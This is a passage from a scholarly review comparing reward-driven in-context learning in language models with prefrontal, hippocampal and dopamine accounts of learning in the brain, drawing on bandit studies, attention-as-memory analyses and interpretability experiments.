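*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a related task. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three each light up red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one.

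Each button starts with a 1/4 probability of being the biased one. A red light is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from another, so one red light raises a button's probability to 1.8/(1.8 + 3), or 0.375. A green light is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely and lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 3), or about 0.06. The best strategy is always to press the available button with the highest probability. A player who did this would name the right button in 67.8% of games.

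The 46 people who completed the experiment were right in about 61% of games, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Several models drew conclusions from the evidence as well as people did, or better, if they could reason at length first. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. On average, long reasoning reduced the losses from faulty conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poor button choices by only 3.0.

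The presses earned no reward, so this experiment tests how models gather information, not how they learn from reward. It does suggest that models newer than GPT-4 are still better at using a record than at deciding what to add to it. Training encouraged both skills in the simulated prefrontal networks because it rewarded useful exploration. Next-token prediction doesn't directly encourage both skills in language models, although further training on bandit tasks can improve their exploration.

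### When names outweigh rewards

The arms of a simulated bandit have no names, but a language model has to read a name for each option, and the name's meaning may affect its choice. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured this effect using three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25. Because the rewards never varied, trying each option once was enough to identify the best.

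In one version, the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". In another, they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and these names were either accurate or swapped so that "Highest" gave a reward of 25. The table gives the models' regret when they recommended clothing to users, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that ignores names, scored 0.15.

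| Model | Random names | Accurate ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With swapped names, OLMo chose the worst option in every round of every game. Starting with an option called "Highest" is reasonable, and people would probably do it too. OLMo's mistake was never trying the other two options, so it couldn't learn that one of them gave a reward of 75 instead of 25.

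Misleading names affected Gemini much less, but its regret still rose to 0.56 when the names pointed to the wrong option and interpreting them required knowledge of clothing. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on names as tasks become more complex. They ran each condition only ten times, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

All three models also explored more when the rewards were negative, unless they were already trying everything. With payoffs of −25, −50 and −75, the differences between the options are the same as before, and so is the best strategy. The team thinks the models learned from their training text to expect rewards on a familiar scale. A simple learner would behave similarly if it started by expecting zero from every option and always picked the one with the highest expected reward. It would stay with its first option after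 a reward of 25 and try another after a reward of −25. In both cases, the first reward matters because of how it compares with an expectation, as in the prediction-error rule. But these results can't show whether the models compute such an error.

Warning that the names might mislead affected exploration only slightly, whereas adding "Make sure to explore" affected it a lot. The added instruction usually helped when the names were misleading and hurt when they were accurate. A prompt can therefore supply the exploration strategy that an experiment is meant to test for.

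Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.2 are among the newest models in these experiments. Of the two, only Gemini played a full game in which its own choices earned rewards. Stronger models have come out since, and they may explore better than the models tested here.

### When a plain bandit algorithm does as well

Some of these tasks don't need a language model to do the learning. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) tested LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that predates large language models, on the same bank messages. A separate program first turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. For each category, LinUCB then fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from those numbers. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction and picks the category with the highest total, so it also tries categories it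 has little data on.

On the bank messages, algorithms of this type often matched or beat Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 learning from rewards in their prompts, with a fraction of the computation. They still benefited from knowledge of language, because the embedding program had learned from text which messages are alike. With that knowledge, sorting the messages by trial and error is fairly easy. The improvement from 6% to 72% is therefore real, but a model could achieve it without a sophisticated internal learning algorithm.

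The team also built a set of movie-recommendation tasks with different kinds of reward. When the reward followed a simple numerical rule, LinUCB's total regret was 37, compared with 190 for a language model that chose directly from its record and 256 for random choice. With one of the more complicated numerical rules, the language model did worse than random choice. It did better when the reward depended on what a text meant. When another language model judged the recommendations, the choosing model's regret was 36 and LinUCB's was 43, a difference within the variation between runs.

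Combining the two approaches gave the best results on the tasks that depended on meaning. The language model estimated the reward of every option several times, and a bandit formula used the average and spread of those estimates to choose. On a task that scored features of the text, regret was 2.6 with this method and 11.5 when the language model chose for itself. The model's estimates were good enough to support much better choices than it made on its own, which again suggests that exploration is its weaker skill.

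## Attention compared with episodic memory and working memory

The recurrent network in the 2018 theory holds everything it has learned about a task in the activity of 48 units. Each new reward changes that activity, and the network keeps no separate record of earlier trials. This resembles working memory. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token in its context and searches them each time it produces a new token. That search seems closer to episodic retrieval, the recall of a particular past event from a cue, which in people depends on the hippocampus.

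A running summary is enough for an ordinary bandit task, because the best choice depends only on how often each arm has given a reward. A searchable record is more useful when the player can't tell in advance which earlier trial will matter.

### How a query finds an earlier trial

Suppose a game shows a picture on each trial, and the player decides whether to press a button. The player pressed and lost when the picture was a sun, won when it was a boat, and lost when it was a tree. The next picture is another boat, drawn a little differently.

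For a query q and earlier trials with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the full attention formula, including the softmax, is

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√D).

The share aᵢ is how much the value of trial i counts in the output. D is how many numbers each key contains, here four, so √D = 2. Dividing by √D stops long keys from producing extreme matches. The value is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The query for the new boat is (0, 3, 1, 0), because this drawing looks slightly like the tree.

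| Earlier trial | Key | Value | q·k | q·k/2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, lost | (4, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Boat, won | (0, 4, 0, 0) | +1 | 12 | 6 | 0.980 |
| Tree, lost | (0, 0, 4, 0) | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0.018 |

The output is 0.980 − 0.018 − 0.002 = 0.96, so the network has retrieved the win with almost no contribution from the two losses. A player who kept only an overall tally would know that pressing had won once in three tries and would probably not press.

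The exponential increases the stronger match's share. If the shares were directly proportional to the matches, the boat would get 0.75 and the tree 0.25, and the output would be only 0.5.

Training determines which trials count as similar. In a real transformer, the picture, the choice and the reward would be separate tokens. An earlier layer would have to combine them into one entry before a later layer could find the reward by matching the picture.

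### Keys and values in the brain

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that human memory also separates keys, the information used to find a memory, from values, the memory's content. They compare keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain the text. In their proposal, the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values.

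Some of their evidence comes from people who can't quite remember an answer but can often judge correctly that they will recognize it, as though the question had matched a key without retrieving its value. Other evidence comes from rats that had learned to expect a shock in one place. A day later they froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different place. Briefly returning them to the original place restored the distinction, except in rats with a damaged hippocampus.

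Gershman and colleagues also argue that people forget mainly because they can't find a memory, not because it is gone. When people learned where words appeared on a display, they could recall fewer locations as time passed, but the ones they recalled were as precise as before. The general claim is hard to refute because a new cue might still bring back a memory that earlier cues did not.

The key-value description is also very broad. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that a simple layer of ordinary weights, trained by gradient descent, gives the same output as a key-value memory that stores every training input as a key and the corresponding error signal as its value. A system can therefore be a key-value memory in this sense without doing anything like recalling an event, so the comparison with episodic memory needs more specific evidence.

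Researchers don't yet know how a brain would write the keys used in attention. One proposed learning rule resembles the plasticity that gives hippocampal cells a place field in a single lap of a track.

### Induction heads and free recall

More specific evidence comes from the order of recall. When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, each recalled word tends to bring back another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than before. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*.

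An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence that has appeared before. Given "light cat table water light cat", it makes "table" more probable. In one version of the mechanism, a head in an earlier layer finds the first "cat" and fetches its position. A head in a later layer then uses that position as its query to find the next word, "table".

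A standard model of free recall, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, has a similar structure. Each studied word becomes linked to a slowly changing context, t, which follows the rule

t(i) = ρt(i−1) + βt_in(i),

where t_in is the context that the new word brings with it, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. If β is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, ρ is about 0.71. A word then contributes 0.70 to the context when it appears, 0.50 one word later and 0.36 after two. Neighboring words therefore have similar contexts. Recalling "cat" brings back its context, which then acts as a cue for its neighbors. The words after "cat" have an advantage because "cat" was part of their context.

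Ji-An and colleagues showed that this model can be rewritten as two layers of linear attention, which omits the softmax and is equivalent to fast weights. They then gave 12 language models a list of random tokens twice and fitted the recall model to each head's attention. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the recall model's average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those for people.

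Part of this match follows from the task, because a network can predict the next token better by using what followed the same token earlier. But copying that token only requires attending to one position, and these heads also attended to nearby positions, as people who recall one item tend to recall its neighbors.

Removing the 10% of attention heads that best fitted the recall model usually made a model worse at using earlier text to predict later text than removing random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues caution that some other property of those heads might explain the result, and that the remaining heads may compensate for the ones removed. The test measured prediction on ordinary web text, so it doesn't show that the removed heads help a model learn from reward.

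### Mazes solved after one reward

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) does include rewards in the context. Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer on two kinds of maze, a five-by-five grid and a branching tree like one that mice learn quickly. In each new maze, the model read a record of another agent's exploration, including any rewards found, and then had to reach the reward from a given starting place. Each location was represented by a random list of numbers that the model had never seen.

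The model's average return was close to the maximum once the record contained one reward in the grid or a few in the tree. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learned each maze from the same record did worse, which is unsurprising because they had no practice on similar mazes. When the record contained only a roundabout route through the grid, the model took a shorter one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choice.

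Recalling a single past event wouldn't produce a shortcut, so Fang and Rajan examined how the model chose its moves. In the grid, the model computed the position of each location and the direction from its current location to the goal. They could read positions and goal directions from the second layer's entries for individual past moves, as well as from its entry for the current location.

In the tree, the model used a different method. The best move is to go down a branch at only six of the tree's 127 locations. Everywhere else, the model can go back toward the root or stay put. As it read the record, the model marked the past moves that lay on the path from the root to the reward. In the last layer, it could then choose the right move using only the entries that involved its current location.

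The model therefore stores partial results in its memory and retrieves them when it has to choose. Fang and Rajan found no sign that it then planned a route step by step, since blocking its access to the locations in between made little difference. It also lacked the value estimates, rising steadily toward the goal, that would guide a simple reinforcement learner. They conclude that its method is neither model-based nor model-free.

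They point out that hippocampal activity during navigation also favors an animal's current location and its goal. However, they trained their model by supervision. For each maze, a program supplied the best action, and training made that action more probable. The experiment shows what attention can do with a record of rewards, but not that training on reward would produce the same method. The model also never chose what to explore.

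### Gates made from keys and queries

Attention can also be compared with working memory. In a well-known account, the basal ganglia and thalamus control gates to groups of prefrontal neurons. An input gate determines whether new information enters a group, and an output gate determines which group influences the next action. Gates are built into LSTM units but not into transformers.

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, tested whether a small transformer would learn to do the same job. The task has two memory slots. At each step the model receives an instruction, a slot and a symbol, such as "store, slot 1, symbol 5", and must output whether the symbol matches the one in that slot. "Store" then puts the new symbol in the slot, while "ignore" leaves the slot unchanged.

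One trained model answered every test question correctly. Its first layer combined the parts of each step into one entry. The keys in its second layer worked like input gates, with entries marked "store" receiving 86.8% of that layer's attention and entries marked "ignore" receiving 0.4%. When the team replaced the key of a stored entry with the key it would have had under "ignore", attention always moved elsewhere. The queries worked like output gates, since changing the slot in the query moved attention to the latest symbol stored in the other slot.

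Models don't always learn this gating mechanism. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models from different random starting weights. Five were perfect and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, but many of the 15 failed the tests for gating. The ones that failed may have relied on shortcuts that usually gave the right answer.

In the prefrontal account, a closed gate keeps information out of working memory, whereas in the transformer an ignored symbol still has an entry in the cache. The model has learned to label that entry so that its queries give it little attention. Traylor and colleagues don't claim that transformers have human working memory, and they note that transformers are poor models of its limits because they can attend to any earlier token.

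### In-context learning and human working memory

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, make a broader argument for the working-memory comparison, based on how fast learning affects slow learning. They compare in-context learning to working memory and weight changes to changes at synapses. If a network can work out the answer from its context, it makes few errors and its weights change little; otherwise, larger errors drive larger weight changes.

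They tested this by having networks sort items into two categories. In the easy version, one feature, such as a line's length, determined the category. In the hard version, the category depended on length and angle together. People learn the easy version better when all examples of one category come first, and the hard version better when the examples are mixed.

A transformer that could learn only through its weights always did better with mixed examples, because when examples were grouped by category, learning the second category overwrote the first. Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer on many easy tasks with grouped examples, which enabled it to learn new ones in context. This transformer did better with grouped examples on the easy version of the task. On the hard version, in-context learning failed, so errors changed the weights and mixed examples were again better.

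The researchers had chosen grouped examples for the training, so the first result was partly due to that choice. More surprisingly, two language models without this training also did better with grouped examples on a related task. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) identify the models as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*.

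Under the same mechanism, people and networks should retain less of what they learn easily. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while success in context doesn't. This agrees with Collins's finding that people learn small sets of associations quickly but remember them less well. But an error in conversation doesn't permanently change a chatbot with fixed weights, so the trade-off applies only during training.

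The trade-off also doesn't show that the fast process is working memory. A network that found the right answer by searching an episodic store would make equally few errors, and its weights would change equally little.

In a related experiment, *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) compared people with several kinds of network. Participants saw a ring of pictures and numbers. The correct number for a picture was always three steps clockwise from its copy in the ring. People who trained on varied pictures mostly learned this rule and got 85.7% right with new pictures. Those who trained mainly on a few repeated pictures memorized the answers and got 17.0% right. Transformers showed the same split, whereas LSTMs learned the training examples but not the rule.

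This doesn't clearly favor attention over the recurrent network of the prefrontal theory, because the whole ring stayed on the screen and people could search it by eye without having to remember the context. Simulations of the prefrontal network also showed that LSTMs can learn in context on other tasks.

### A network with both kinds of memory

*Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018), by the researchers behind the prefrontal theory, had already combined episodic and working memory. It addressed a weakness in their recurrent networks, which lose what they have learned about a task when the next one begins. If the first task comes back, the network has to explore it again.

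They gave an LSTM a separate episodic store. At the end of a task, the store saves the LSTM's contents, with a description of the surroundings as the key. When similar surroundings return, it retrieves the saved contents with the closest key and adds them back:

c(t) = i∘c_new + f∘c(t−1) + r∘c_saved.

Here c is the contents of the LSTM, and ∘ means multiplying two lists number by number. The gates i, f and r have values between 0 and 1, and control how much new input, current memory and retrieved memory contribute, respectively. The gates i and f are standard in an LSTM, and Ritter and colleagues added r.

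In one experiment, the network played bandits with ten arms, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. A handwritten character, drawn differently each time, identified each bandit. With the weights frozen, regret fell each time the network played the same bandit again, while an LSTM without the store did not improve. After a few visits, the network did better than the Gittins index and Thompson sampling, although neither retained information from earlier visits.

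This network learned from reward in its outer loop, unlike the transformers trained by Fang and Rajan and by Traylor and colleagues, so it more directly supports the idea that reward can train a system to use episodic retrieval. But its designers decided when to save a memory and what to save. Each memory also summarizes a whole task, whereas a transformer has an entry for every token.

### Capacity, decay, interference and selective writing

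| | 2018 network | Human working memory | Human episodic memory | Transformer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Fixed number of units | A few items | Very large | One entry per token, up to the context limit |
| Decay | Depends on learned gates | Fades unless maintained | Harder to find over time | None until the context is deleted |
| Interference | New contents mix with old | Items compete for limited space | Similar memories compete at recall | Similar keys compete for attention |
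| Writing | Gates select | Gates select | Single events, errors especially | Every token |

On capacity, attention is much closer to episodic memory than to working memory. It is less like either of them in decay, because the cache keeps every entry intact for as long as the context lasts. (The fast-weight layers in hybrid models are an exception, since their contents can fade.)

Attention can still fail to retrieve a stored entry. In the example with the pictures, the boat's scaled match was 6. If every other entry had a match of 0, the boat's share would be e⁶/(e⁶ + n), or about 403/(403 + n), where n is the number of other entries. With 10 others, the share is 0.98. With 400 it is 0.50, and with 4,000 it is 0.09, although the boat's own entry hasn't changed. Similar entries lower the share faster. If the others were all trees with a match of 2, about 55 would reduce the boat's share to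 0.50. Training can reduce the problem by making matches sharper, but it arises in much the same way as the retrieval interference that Gershman and colleagues describe in people.

This suggests an experiment that could be run on both animals and language models. Between a rewarded trial and a later test of it, one group would have many unrelated trials and another would have a few very similar ones. If the learner depends on a small working memory, any new material it has to remember should impair its performance on the test, whereas if it searches a large store, similar trials should impair performance most.

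### What this changes in the prefrontal comparison

No single part of a transformer corresponds to the prefrontal network. The key-value cache and the attention that searches it are most like episodic memory, except that the cache also holds partial results and disappears with the context. The activations for the current token are more like the contents of working memory, because they have a fixed size and directly determine the next output. They last for only one step, though, so the model has to retrieve anything older from the cache. The learned keys and queries can act as gates, as the basal ganglia and thalamus do in the brain.

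The prefrontal network working with the hippocampus, as in Ritter's model, is therefore a better biological counterpart to in-context reinforcement learning than the prefrontal network alone. Similar behavior is not evidence that a monkey and a language model use the same kind of memory. When both choose correctly after one rewarded trial, the monkey may have kept the result in its prefrontal activity while the model used attention to retrieve it from its context.

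The frozen-weights test also applies differently to transformers and brains, because a transformer can add an entry to its cache without changing any weights, whereas storing a new episode in the brain probably requires changes at synapses, many of them in the hippocampus. If someone could freeze all of an animal's synapses, an animal that learned the way a transformer does would therefore fail the test that the transformer passes.

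## Value and prediction-error signals inside language models

A language model that does better when its context contains rewards may just be using attention to find an earlier success and repeat it, or it may be estimating the value of each option and using prediction errors to correct the estimates. Both methods can lead to the same choices, so researchers have looked for values and prediction errors in the models' activations.

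### Prediction errors in a two-step game

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a simple text game. The model first picked left or right, which earned no points but led to an apple or an orange. It then picked left or right again and got its points. In one game, going left led to the apple, and going right from there earned 9 points.

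The first choice matters only because of what it leads to, which is the kind of problem the temporal-difference error solves. The team used a version that gives a value Q(s, a) to each action a in each state s:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learner then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate. Suppose that going left at the start has a value of 4 so far, and the best action at the apple has a value of 9. Going left earns nothing, but with γ = 0.99 the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91. With α = 0.1, the value of going left rises to 4.49. If γ were 0, only immediate points would count, and the learner would have no reason to prefer either first move.

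This procedure is called Q-learning. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds to expose it to a range of outcomes. It scored significantly above chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed roughly at chance. Q-learning also predicted Llama's choices better than the version with γ = 0, on average assigning the choices in a game about four times the probability.

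But the game can't show whether Llama was planning. Unlike in the two-step task that Wang's simulated network learned, a given move always led to the same place, so a player who looked ahead would make much the same choices as one who used Q-learning.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

For every token, each of Llama's 80 layers passes on a list of 8,192 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates such a list into a set of features and rebuilds the list from them. Its training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and active features, so only a few features are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. Researchers can then see when a feature becomes active, or set it to zero, rebuild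 the list, and put it back into the model.

The method often falls short of this ideal. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features are often noisy or specific to particular tokens.

Demircan's team trained an autoencoder for each layer, using activations recorded at the word "pick", just before each choice. They looked for features that rose and fell with the prediction errors of a Q-learning program playing the same games. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, so the two shared about a third of their variation. When the team changed the points or the routes partway through a game, the feature jumped much as the error did. Other features tracked the values of the actions.

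The 0.58 figure is probably somewhat inflated. It is the best match among all 80 layers, and the team averaged the error over the last four moves partly because this gave a good fit.

### Altering the features

When the team set the layer 34 feature to zero before each choice, Llama scored significantly lower and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Multiplying the feature by −10 also weakened the correlations of later features with both values and errors, so later layers seem to depend on it. As a control, the team zeroed the layer 34 feature least related to the error, which did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. This control is weak because such a feature might do little in this game anyway. A better control would be an equally active feature that represents something else.

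In a second task, Llama read the record of a Q-learning program navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted the program's next move. The program lost a point for each step, except the step that reached the goal, which earned a point. Llama predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones. Some features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the program's errors, and zeroing four of them made the predictions significantly worse. But Llama was predicting another learner's moves, so these features might describe that learner's values rather than values Llama would use for its own choices.

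The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence drawn from 15 words, in which any of four others could follow each word, and learned to predict the next word with 24.3% accuracy, out of a possible 25%. The team compared Llama's features with a learner that uses temporal-difference errors to estimate how often each word will come up in the near future. The correlation with those errors reached 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of surprise at the next word. Zeroing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy to 18.9%.

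This last result could explain why a model trained to predict text computes such errors. Demircan and colleagues suggest that temporal-difference learning may help the model predict the next token by giving it a more general picture of a task. If so, the signals are general prediction errors that can be about reward or other things.

### Simpler explanations and other models

A reviewer suggested that Llama might only be looking up its best earlier round and repeating its actions. In the two-step game, Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than this look-up rule. In the small grid, the look-up rule and Q-learning made nearly the same predictions, so the team tried a seven-by-seven grid with a new starting position each time. The look-up rule stayed around chance there, while Llama still learned to predict the moves.

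This rules out a very simple kind of retrieval. A model could also find every earlier visit to its current square and combine what happened after each one, which would be harder to distinguish from Q-learning. At least one transformer learns from reward without the usual values, since Fang and Rajan found no value estimates rising toward the goal in the one they trained on mazes.

Demircan's team repeated most of the analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B and found similar correlations. But neither model played the two-step game as well as Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well. A model can therefore contain features that track prediction errors without being good at learning from reward. The team did not test the effects of zeroing features in these two models.

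All three models date from 2024, and the original team ran these replications. Newer models are much more capable and have usually had far more reinforcement fine-tuning, so they may learn from rewards differently.

### Expected success during reasoning

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models as they solved problems, mostly in mathematics, with no rewards in the context. "Value" here means the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from the text so far.

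The team trained a probe, a small network that reads one layer's activations and estimates this probability. They then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with those it relied on least. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, and the team named the remaining ones "value neurons". A "neuron" here is a single number in a layer's output. They found such neurons in several small and mid-sized models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Phi.

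Before a model began its answer, these neurons predicted only roughly whether it would solve the problem. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, they ranked the pair correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length. Question length did better for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest of the four models compared. The neurons may therefore partly reflect how hard a problem looks.

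To find "dopamine neurons", the team split each solution into paragraphs and had the model continue many times from the end of each one. If 3 in 10 continuations succeed when started just before a paragraph and 8 in 10 succeed when started just after it, the error for that paragraph is about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors in two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and again needed only a small fraction of its inputs. One activation in layer 5 peaked when a model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The team used only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so the results provide little evidence about smaller surprises.

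They also set the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2 of the 7-billion-parameter model to zero:

| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Doing the same in layer 5 cut accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%, while zeroing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but it is less clear that this is because they represent value. Losing an estimate of success shouldn't by itself leave a model unable to do mathematics. Small disturbances also have more chances to cause an error in a long solution than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and note that the chosen neurons might overlap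 with ones that have unusually large activations.

The evidence on the dopamine neurons is mostly correlational. The team did show that the signal is useful, by having a program generate four versions of each next paragraph and keep the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. But the program made the choice, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the signal when working alone.

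### A transformer that computes the errors by design

Whether a transformer could run temporal-difference learning in its activations is a separate question, and mathematics can answer it. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it can, using linear attention, the simplified form without the softmax. The input lists a series of steps, each with a description of the current state, a description of the next state and the reward. With suitable fixed weights, each layer carries out the update

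w ← w + (α/n) Σ [r + γw·φ′ − w·φ]φ,

where φ and φ′ describe the current and next states, the sum runs over the n steps, and w·φ is the estimated value of a state. The numbers in w are not weights of the transformer. They exist only implicitly, in its activations.

Suppose the record contains a tone, then a light, then 10 drops of juice. If γ is 0.9 and each layer corrects the whole error, the calculation goes as follows:

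| | Error at tone | Error at light | Value of tone | Value of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The prediction error moves from the light to the tone, as the dopamine response does during training. An animal needs repeated experience for this, whereas the transformer does it in two layers while reading a single record. The network overwrites each reward in the input with the prediction error for that step, and the next layer uses this error to correct the values, so the error signal does drive the learning.

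Training can also find this solution. Jiuqi Wang's team trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, using temporal-difference errors to adjust its weights. The training did not require the network to use any particular method internally, but the final weights closely matched the ones in the proof. The match appeared only when the tasks varied enough. For a single layer, the team also proved that weights of roughly this form stay in that form under further training, but did not prove that training always reaches them.

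These networks estimate values but don't choose actions, and they were trained directly on temporal-difference errors. Jiuqi Wang and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can implement the mechanism, which makes the findings in Llama more plausible. They don't show that Llama, which learned from text, uses the same mechanism.

### How far the comparison with dopamine goes

In the prefrontal theory, dopamine carries information about the latest reward to the network and, more slowly, adjusts the network's synapses. The error signals in language models can match only the first role, because the model computes them in its forward pass and they change no weights. The closest equivalent to the second is the training algorithm, which doesn't run during an ordinary conversation.

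The timing also differs. Dopamine neurons respond briefly when an outcome arrives, whereas Demircan's team recorded Llama's features just before the next choice and matched them to an average over several moves. The layer 34 feature may be closer to a running record of recent prediction errors than to a burst of dopamine. The features that track action values have a more natural counterpart in the orbitofrontal neurons that represent value in Hattori's mice.

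A correlation with prediction errors doesn't show that a feature drives learning. Zeroing the feature before every choice doesn't show this either, because Llama might need it to make a good choice from what it has already learned, rather than to learn from the latest outcome.

A stronger test would copy the experiment in which Stopper and colleagues triggered and suppressed dopamine in rats. The experimenter would raise the error feature once, after one outcome, and leave the written reward unchanged. The altered activations would stay in the key-value cache, where they could affect later choices. If the feature drives learning, the model should pick the option that led to that outcome more often in later rounds, and lowering the feature should have the opposite effect.

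## Which kinds of training produce in-context learning from reward

In the prefrontal theory, reward drives the outer loop. Llama 3 70B learned mostly by predicting text, yet it contains signals that resemble reward prediction errors. An outer loop may therefore not need reward to produce an inner loop that uses reward. Researchers have trained networks on several kinds of data and tested which networks can then learn new tasks with their weights fixed.

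### Predicting text as an outer loop

Text contains many tasks, usually with no indication of which one comes next. If a document pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", and then gives "early", the best prediction is "late". If another document pairs English words with their French translations, the best prediction after "early" is "tôt". A model can't predict both documents well by storing a single answer for "early" in its weights, so it has to infer the task from the preceding pairs.

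*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Xie and colleagues that language models infer the hidden variables behind a text and so carry out a form of Bayesian inference. Ortega and colleagues made the same argument about bandits.

Some text also records trial and error, such as a forum thread where a programmer tries one fix, reports that it failed and tries another. To predict the programmer's next message, a model has to use information about what has already failed. It is unclear to what extent this kind of text contributes to learning from reward.

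The training data need certain properties for this to work. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that in-context learning emerged when items came in bursts and many of them were rare, and was stronger when the meanings of items changed. Ordinary language has all these properties. A rare surname may appear twenty times in one news article and almost nowhere else, so a model can store little about it in its weights but can learn a lot from earlier sentences in the article. In the initial experiments, models could not learn well both in context and in their weights at the same time.

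When trained on these data, transformers learned in context but recurrent networks did not. The recurrent networks in the prefrontal simulations did learn in context, but they were trained on one short task after another. The 2022 experiments also concern learning from a few examples, so they explain in-context learning in general better than learning from reward.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested learning from reward by having GPT-3 choose between two slot machines in each of five imaginary casinos, ten times per casino, with all the earlier results in the prompt. Its choices improved within each casino and from one casino to the next. After four casinos, it did about as well as a greedy player and slightly worse than UCB. Its average estimate of how many points a machine would give fell from 545 beforehand to 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. A long enough context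 can therefore do part of what the outer loop does, adapting the model's expectations to the kind of task without changing its weights.

### Imitating an agent while it learns

If predicting records of trial and error helps, a network trained on nothing else should learn well from reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried this in four steps:

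1. They trained a separate agent on each of many tasks, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the agent's weights.
2. They saved each agent's whole learning history, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones.
3. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it.
4. They fixed the transformer's weights and gave it a new task with an empty context, which its own actions and rewards then filled.

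In step 3, the training minimizes −Σ log P(a(t) | h(t−1), o(t)), where a(t) is the agent's action, h(t−1) is the history so far and o(t) is the current observation. This loss has no term for earning reward. But the agents in the histories keep improving, so the best prediction after a run of mediocre episodes is the action of a slightly better agent. When the transformer takes that action, the result enters its context, and it then predicts the actions of an even better agent.

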